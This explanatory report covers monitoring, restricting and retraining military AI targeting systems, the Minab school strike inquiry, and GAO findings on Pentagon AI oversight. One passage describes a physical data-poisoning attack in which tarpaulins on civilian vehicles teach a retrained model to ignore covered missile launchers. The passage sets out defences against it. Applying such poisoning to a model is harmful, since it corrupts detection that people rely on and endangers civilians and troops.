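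The harm depends on what people do with the output. If the fleet meets 100 desert vehicles a month, the model will miss about 35, 20 more than at 85 per cent recall. Those misses may do little harm if a patrol checks each road anyway, but they could be disastrous if a convoy sets out because the operator's screen showed no vehicles. False detections matter most when an artillery unit fires at them without checking.

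### Five possible responses

| Response | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Continued use with a warning | The decline is small and users can catch the errors | People stop noticing a warning that is always there |
| Narrower operating envelope | The errors are concentrated in conditions or uses that the unit can avoid | The unit may need the system most in those conditions |
| More human checking | Most errors are false detections, which a person can inspect | It takes staff and time, and checking the marks does not reveal misses |
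| Return to an earlier version | The problem began with an update | The earlier version may fail in current conditions |
| Withdrawal | The errors are severe and nothing else controls them | The unit loses everything the system did well |

For each possible response, a programme should compare the current system with what the unit would use instead. For example, operators with the model might find 70 of every 100 desert vehicles, while operators watching the same video without it find 55 and patrols alone find 20. The unit would then find 15 fewer vehicles if it switched off the model and 50 fewer if it grounded the drone. Failing the 85 per cent requirement is therefore not enough reason to withdraw the drone. If the model also marked farm trucks that artillery then attacked, the unit might do best to switch off its marks and keep the video.

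Withdrawing a system like Maven during a campaign would have much larger effects. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US forces using it against Iran worked at more than double the tempo of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Staff who lost the software would have to do more by hand and might be out of practice. The Pentagon's Responsible AI checklist, *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, prompts teams to monitor for this loss of skill.

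However, the number of targets is a poor measure of the loss. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory (O'Connor 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). A slower pace might matter little when the targets are buildings, which stay where they are, but a great deal when they are mobile missile launchers about to fire.

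### Who may decide

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 defines *governable* AI as including the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. It does not name the person who may give the order. The checklist asks teams to set up procedures for disengaging, deactivating or rolling back a system, again without naming anyone. A programme should settle this before fielding. For the invented drone, it could divide the authority as follows:

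- An operator may switch off the model's marks on one drone immediately, and must report why.
- The unit's commander may restrict where the unit uses the drone, or require a second source for its detections.
- The programme manager may suspend a version across the fleet or restore an earlier one, after consulting the operational test agency.
- The theatre commander may keep a suspended version in use in an emergency, with written reasons and an expiry date.

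Restricting a system should be easier than lifting the restriction, because a mistaken restriction is usually easier to reverse than a mistaken attack. But the programme manager may be too cautious because they won't have to fight without the drone, while a commander who needs it tonight may dismiss a valid alarm. The emergency exception lets the commander accept the risk and requires a record of who accepted it.

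Software could also disengage the model automatically. This makes sense when one drone's camera reports a fault, but it is riskier for a whole fleet. A false alarm could switch off every drone at once, and an enemy who learned what triggers the alarm could set it off with smoke.

### When an earlier version is worse

Returning to an earlier version seems safe because it has already passed its tests, but conditions may have changed since then. Suppose version 4 of the drone's model found 94 per cent of ordinary vehicles and 30 per cent of vehicles under camouflage nets. Nets were rare at the time, so its overall score was close to 94 per cent. The developer then trained version 5 on more nets, and it finds 90 per cent of ordinary vehicles and 80 per cent of those under nets. If two-fifths of the enemy's vehicles now have nets, the expected recall is:

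version 4: 0.6 × 94% + 0.4 × 30% = 68%

version 5: 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 80% = 86%

If version 5 began to mark too many civilian lorries, restoring version 4 might solve that problem but would more than double the share of vehicles missed. Before switching back, the programme should run version 4 on recent labelled images, which may take only an afternoon if it has kept a working copy.

The old version may also be incompatible with newer cameras or software. Installing it takes time even if it is compatible, and one item on the checklist is whether rolling out an update will involve risky downtime. The programme could restore the old version on a few drones at a time, so that the unit always has some available.

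### Risks of retraining on field data

Developers can often repair a model by training it on images of its failures, but mistakes in the labels affect the next version. Suppose drones film 1,000 vehicles in the desert. The model marks 650, and operators notice another 50. If the developer treats everything else in the video as background, the other 300 vehicles enter the training data as examples of empty ground. This trains the new model to ignore the kinds of vehicle the old one missed. Independent labellers would find many of the 300, but hiring them costs more than reusing the operators' decisions.

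Manual 5000.101 requires test plans to identify the regression tests and other checks that a model needs as developers train it. After developers fix a model's performance in the desert, these checks should also cover forests and towns, where the new version may perform worse than the old one.

An adversary may try to influence the new training data. The manual defines *data poisoning* as an attack that manipulates the data used to train, validate or test an AI model to produce undesirable outcomes. The attacker may not need access to a computer. For example, an enemy who suspects that the drone programme retrains on local video could park tractors under blue tarpaulins for several weeks. Patrols would find the tractors, and labellers would mark them as civilian. The new model may then learn to treat blue tarpaulins as a sign of a civilian vehicle, and the enemy could put them over its missile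 launchers. Checking the labels wouldn't expose the trick, because every label is right.

The manual requires live-fire testing to include data poisoning, and programme managers must have a strategy to limit the harm that field inputs can do to a model. The drone's programme could record the origin of every training image, cap the share from any one area or week, and test new versions of the model on military vehicles under coverings that appear mostly on civilian vehicles in the training images. Refusing to retrain the model would avoid this attack but leave it vulnerable to new camouflage.

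### Restricting the drone in the desert

In the desert example, no update came before the alarm, so there is no reason to restore an earlier version. Retraining may help, but it takes time. The best immediate response is to restrict the system's use in the desert while re-testing it there.

The unit can keep flying over desert and use the model's marks to send out patrols, but it may not report a desert road as clear just because the model marked nothing. Artillery may not fire at a desert detection without a second source. Operators also search the whole picture during desert flights, so each can watch fewer drones. Temperate and urban flights continue as before. The desert flights also provide images for labelling, which a complete ban would cut off.

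The re-test needs the 345 or so independent vehicles calculated earlier, and typical operators should take part. Before it starts, the programme decides what each result will mean:

| Result in the desert | Decision |
|---|---|
| Model reaches 85% recall, with no increase in false detections of civilian vehicles | Lift the restriction |
| Model falls short, but model and operator together find at least 85% | Allow reports of clear roads if operators keep the lighter workload, but still require a second source before artillery fires |
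| Model and operator together find fewer than 85% | Keep the restriction until a new version passes |

The restriction should have a review date, perhaps in six weeks, but it should not expire automatically if the re-test is late. Otherwise, full use would resume without new evidence whenever a shortage of test staff delayed the re-test.

### The Minab school strike

After people have died, investigators have to explain a particular decision, and they cannot do that with an estimate of average recall. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, at least one US missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children. The building had once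 belonged to the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base, but it had been fenced off and turned into a school more than a decade earlier.

In September, US media reported, citing American officials, that Pentagon investigators had found three contributing factors: flawed intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on AI. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of those reports, gives more detail. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noted the changes in 2019, but in a system that was not linked to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets.

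A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence. The reply leaves open whether Maven's screens or training gave staff a reason to expect such a warning. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Even if Maven did recommend it, that would not prove a model error, because software that works as designed can still recommend a school if its database lists the building as a military site.

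Former military officials and others familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti (2026), for an earlier article titled *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, or had failed to add it to the target database. They thought the base had probably been on a list that Central Command had compiled over decades. Reviewers would normally check such a target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they noticed an anomaly, they could ask for computer vision software to compare old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

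Both accounts cite an outdated record, but they differ over how much reliance on Maven contributed. Both depend largely on unnamed sources, some of whom may have an interest in blaming the software or the staff. The public evidence therefore does not establish how much each factor contributed.

The Pentagon had not published its findings on the Iran school strike by 26 November, according to O'Connor, although lawmakers had demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed Bloomberg's reporting that the defence secretary's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. By contrast, after a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted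 responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

### Records that would separate the causes

An investigator's first task is to stop routine deletion and copy the databases, software and logs as they were at the time of the strike. If staff correct the target database without keeping the old version, nobody can show exactly what data was available to Maven or its users. The table lists the records that would help distinguish between the possible causes at Minab.

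| Possible cause | Records needed | Finding that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated source data | The target's entry, with the date and origin of each fact; the images and no-strike list in use; the 2019 note and who could read it | The entry listed the school as military, and later steps relied on it |
| Model error | The exact versions, inputs, instructions, outputs and confidence scores | The software had current evidence of a school but still classified the building as military |
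| Operator error | The screens that staff saw, their actions and times, and the procedure they had to follow | Staff had a clear warning or a recent image, and time to check it, but approved the target anyway |
| Faulty design or procedure | Maven's requirements, training material and past warnings; staffing and deadlines | Staff had been led to expect a check that the software did not make, or had too little time for their own |

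The *no-strike list* is the Pentagon's list of protected sites, such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, a former official, told the Associated Press that the list was well known to be out of date and that cuts to his office had stopped its work on updating the list. Investigators would need the edition in force on 28 February to determine whether an outdated list affected what happened at Minab.

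They could then replay the case by running the original software on the original data, and again with only the 2019 note added. If Maven recommended the building in the first run but not in the second, the missing note probably mattered. If it recommended the building both times, investigators would need to find out whether the software could read the note and was designed to act on such notes. Software with random output, such as a language model, would need many runs.

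Investigators could also show the original screens to people who had not taken part, under the same time limit and mixed with other targets so that the reviewers couldn't guess which case was under investigation. If 18 of 20 approved the strike, a fault in the information or procedure would be more likely than one person's carelessness. If only two approved it, investigators would look more closely at the original reviewer. Interviews would help explain why people acted as they did, but a log is a more reliable record of what was on the screen than anyone's memory.

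The strike may have had more than one cause. An old database entry could have started the error, and rushed reviewers could have missed it. Investigators should therefore ask at each step whether different information or a different action would have prevented the strike, rather than look for a single culprit. Central Command commissioned the Minab investigation and was reviewing its findings in July, so investigators outside the command would need the same records to check them.

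Without waiting for the answer, Central Command could require a recent image and a check for schools and hospitals before it approves any fixed target. If each target took ten minutes, 1,000 targets would take 167 hours of work, or a little over eight hours for each of 20 analysts. The analysts could do most of this work before a campaign, because the buildings on a list compiled over decades are already known. They could repeat the check for sites that have changed. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features to prevent such harm, "so they don't get them".

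## Judging whether a programme monitors adequately

After an incident, investigators need the system's versions, inputs and logs. A reviewer, perhaps from an operational test agency, a service headquarters or Congress's audit office, can check beforehand whether a programme keeps these records and anyone uses them. Many programmes must already have a monitoring plan under the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, so the harder job is to find out whether the plan works.

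### The guidebook's four questions

The Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental tests divides the testing of an AI system into four steps. The first three cover the data, the model and the complete system, and the fourth covers the system after fielding. The table paraphrases the fourth step's questions and suggests evidence that would answer them for the invented surveillance drone.

| Step 4 question | Evidence for the drone |
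|---|---|
| Does the programme have plans and processes to track drift? | The last three drift reports and audits, with the dates of the flights they cover |
| Will it still have, and pay for, the diagnostics, simulations and test facilities it used in development? | A budget for the current year, and a simulator that runs the current model |
| Do its measurements let it decide when to retrain or update the model? | A written limit for each measurement, and a past decision that relied on one |
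| Will it have the people, data and equipment to retrain the model and evaluate the result? | The names of the staff, and the date they last trained and tested a version |

Two of the four questions are about resources. The guidebook warns that a programme with AI has to keep test teams, tools and facilities that other programmes might shrink or close after fielding. It also notes that some of its questions won't apply to every programme.

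A manager can answer yes to all four questions in a meeting without producing anything. The reviewer should therefore ask for records.

### What to ask for

| Item | What the reviewer should find | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Results for every condition in the operating envelope, and the hash of the tested model file | An overall score and a version number |
| Monitoring plan | A limit for each measurement, the response if performance passes it, and a named person who must act, with a deputy | A promise to monitor performance "regularly" |
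| Recent labelled samples | A random audit of the current version, including video in which the model marked nothing | Checks of the model's detections only |
| Log of changes and decisions | Every update, new camera, new region and alarm, with the date, the decision and the reason | Alarms with no decision beside them |
| Funds for re-testing | Money, staff and range time for at least one unplanned re-test | A plan to request money once a problem appears |

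The age of an audit matters less than what has changed since. If the drone gets a new model every month, a six-month-old audit describes a version that units no longer use. The same audit might still be adequate if nobody has updated the model and the drone is flying over the same terrain in the same season.

The reviewer should also compare the items with each other. One quick check is to pick a drone at random, calculate the hash of its model file, and look for that hash in the log and the test results. If the hash is missing from either, the drone is running a version that the programme did not test or did not record.

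The re-test fund needs a similar check. With the made-up staff times used earlier, a reserve of 50 staff days would cover a model test and an integration test but not an operational test, which takes 1,000. A programme with that reserve could find out that a new model was worse, but not whether operators could compensate for it.

Reviews also take staff time, and a small team could spend weeks writing reports for a reviewer instead of labelling video. The reviewer can limit this by asking for the records the team already uses. If the team has to create a document for the review, it probably wasn't relying on one before.

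### Plans that work only on paper

Suppose the drone's plan calls for a monthly audit of 20 vehicles, with an alarm if recall is significantly below the required 85 per cent. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, the alarm would go off only if the model missed at least 7 of the 20. If true recall fell to 70 per cent, that would happen in about 39 per cent of audits. With 200 vehicles per audit, nearly every audit would detect the fall. A reviewer should therefore ask how large a decline the audit can detect, and how reliably.

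A plan can also be too slow even when everyone follows it. For the drone, the delays might be:

- up to 30 days until the month's flights are complete
- 21 days to label the sample
- up to 30 days until the next board meeting
- 7 days for the board's order to reach the units

A fault could therefore last 88 days before anyone acted on it. If recall had dropped by eight percentage points and the fleet met 200 vehicles a month, the model would miss about 47 more vehicles over those 88 days. The plan could shorten the delay by letting the named owner restrict the drone's use before the board meets.

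Missing data can be mistaken for a good result. If a radio update stops the drones from sending images, the drift software has nothing to compare and gives no alarm. The plan needs a separate alarm for missing data, and the monitoring screen should show "no data" instead of the last good result. A plan also fails if nobody holds the post responsible for it, for example if it names the chief data scientist as owner and that post has been vacant for months.

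To find such faults, the reviewer can follow some real alarms from start to finish. Suppose the log contains 60 alarms from the past year, and 12 never led to a decision. A random sample of 10 has a 91 per cent chance of including at least one of those 12. This check covers only logged alarms, so the reviewer should also start from a known event, such as the fleet's move to the desert, and see whether it appears in the log.

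A reviewer can test the whole monitoring process with a drill, feeding old desert video into a copy of the monitoring system as if it came from this week's flights. The software should flag the change, an analyst should request labels, and the owner should choose a response. The reviewer records how long each step takes. The unit's commander needs to know about the drill so that nobody grounds real drones. Success would show that the programme can respond to a change of terrain, but would be weak evidence that it can respond to camouflage, which the software may not flag.

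### Evidence from real programmes

Public evidence about real programmes mostly describes their procedures and seldom includes measured performance in the field. For example, the Navy's work with the Defense Innovation Unit on underwater target recognition cut update time, as described earlier, and a Navy official said that developers had trained the models against more threats. Neither shows how many more targets the new models find. For that, a reviewer would need the recall and false detections of the old and new versions on the same withheld recordings. The reviewer should also ask what prompted each update, because fast retraining doesn't prove that anybody noticed a decline.

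The Pentagon's accuracy figures for Maven from 2024 are more useful than a general assurance that the software works, especially since they include results in bad weather, where it performed poorly. A reviewer would still need to know which version of the software produced them, how many objects they cover and who established the correct answers.

According to GAO's April 2026 review of AI purchases, Maven's managers changed their approach to suppliers. The early contracts were weak because the department wanted Maven quickly and first funded it without well-defined requirements. Officials are now adding measures and performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts. They also gave several suppliers small contracts to test their products before making larger commitments. The process is sensible, but these are officials' accounts of it, and the review gives no field results to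 show whether the models improved. A supplier's own performance claim deserves even less weight until testers have reproduced it on data the supplier has not seen.

A civilian case in the same review shows why the log matters. Staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency found that their damage-assessment model, since retired, had trouble telling types of dwelling apart. They also expected it to be less accurate on images from regions unlike those in its training data. They told the supplier but didn't write any of this down, so others using the same contract might never have learned of it. Noticing and predicting such weaknesses is a large part of monitoring, but a reviewer who asked for the records would have had no evidence that the staff had done it.

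Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed on the subject had difficulty choosing how to test AI before and after buying it. In one of the clearer routines, the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, runs leading language models through the same tests over time, partly to see whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. Army officials working on Project Linchpin, which provides shared AI infrastructure and testing, said that buyers often budget for training a model but overlook the infrastructure it needs afterwards. A reviewer should check whether a monitoring budget leaves out that infrastructure too.

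### The audit office's survey of ten AI uses

In an October 2026 study, GAO examined how the Pentagon carries out its Responsible AI policy. Under the policy, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer provides guidance, and the department's *components*, such as the military services and defence agencies, do most of the work. GAO surveyed ten components about one AI use each. The uses included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which can carry out a series of tasks with little supervision.

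The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. Seven respondents said the system's outputs would be monitored continuously after deployment, and three did not know. Six said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said they had not. Nine components had set up or begun to set up oversight bodies in their guidance, and seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities.

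The seven positive answers are statements of intent, and they don't show that anyone had set a limit, labelled a sample or responded to an alarm. The three uncertain answers leave open whether there was a plan, since a colleague of the respondent may have had one. But they are a bad sign, because the system relies on the components to do the monitoring and a central office won't necessarily do it for them.

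Some components described practical obstacles. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the study, reports that the Marine Corps could not get Responsible AI tools in its classified environment. The Air Force said that it had too little information about the data, algorithms or characteristics of suppliers' proprietary models. A programme with either problem could have a good monitoring plan but be unable to carry it out.

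Ten cases are too few to describe the department, and GAO warned against generalising from them. They were not a random sample, and even if they had been, seven out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 40 to 89 per cent. They make up less than 3 per cent of the department's 378 reported uses, and officials thought the real total was probably higher. The answers predate the January 2026 strategy that directed the department to move faster, although GAO updated its case summaries to March 2026.

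The study's staffing findings don't depend on the sample. In February 2026, the Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten posts, and officials told GAO it was unlikely to fill more during a restructuring. The council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four components said that during this gap they had run into problems that discussion with others could have helped solve. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 Responsible AI plan were still unfinished.

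GAO recommended that the department define the council's responsibilities and how often it meets, and that it address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both recommendations, but EconoTimes reported in late October that they were still open, with no completion date. According to Bot Mutiny, GAO's earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce were also still open in May 2026. In an earlier report, GAO had asked for a timeline for defining and identifying that workforce. Until the department knows who its AI staff are, it will find it hard to answer the guidebook's question about whether there are enough people to retrain and evaluate models.

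### Staff cuts at the operational test office

The operational test director's office is the main central check on testing from outside the programmes and services. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a large cut to it on 27 May 2025. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), limited the office to 30 civilian posts and 15 military staff. He argued that the office had redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery, and he expected to save $300 million a year.

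Sources agree on the 30 civilian posts but not on the number before the cut:

| Count before the cut | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled | GAO's findings, as reported by Breaking Defense |
| 89 authorised civilian posts | The total of GAO's breakdown by area of work |
| 82 civilians and 12 military staff | A defence official quoted by DefenseScoop |

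The first row comes from Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), and the second from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The official's figures, reported by DefenseScoop, help explain why some critics say Hegseth cut the office in half. Counting military staff, it would have gone from 94 people to 45. Authorised civilian posts fell by 76 per cent, from 126 to 30.

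It is unclear whether the department has reversed any of this. GAO's breakdown lists 45 posts in January 2026 under a heading for civilian positions, which would be a partial recovery from 30. But 45 is also the sum of the 30 civilian and 15 military places in Hegseth's memorandum, so the figure may include military staff. Congress has since required the department to request enough money for the director's duties. In an August 2026 letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, were still urging Hegseth to reverse the cuts.

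GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The staff who assess individual weapons told GAO they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. The end of a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because of cancellations and mergers, but the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about two to about six.

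Fast-track programmes receive especially little central attention. The oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the "middle tier" route in February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff feared that the services could use the route to avoid operational tests. An AI programme placed on it for legitimate reasons could still have no central reviewer.

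GAO examined the oversight of weapons in general and did not measure how well the office reviews AI monitoring. The cuts still matter for AI monitoring because the director is supposed to write the standards for data collection after fielding and review the test plans of AI programmes on the list. A reviewer with six programmes, some in unfamiliar fields, is more likely to check that a monitoring plan exists than to trace its alarms or run a drill. The services could fill part of the gap by having their operational test agencies review programmes outside the list, if those agencies have the staff.

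Outsiders can check less than before. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the office removed all its public reports from its website that year. Those annual reports had covered major weapons, and readers could use them to see which problems testers had found and whether a programme had fixed them by the following year.
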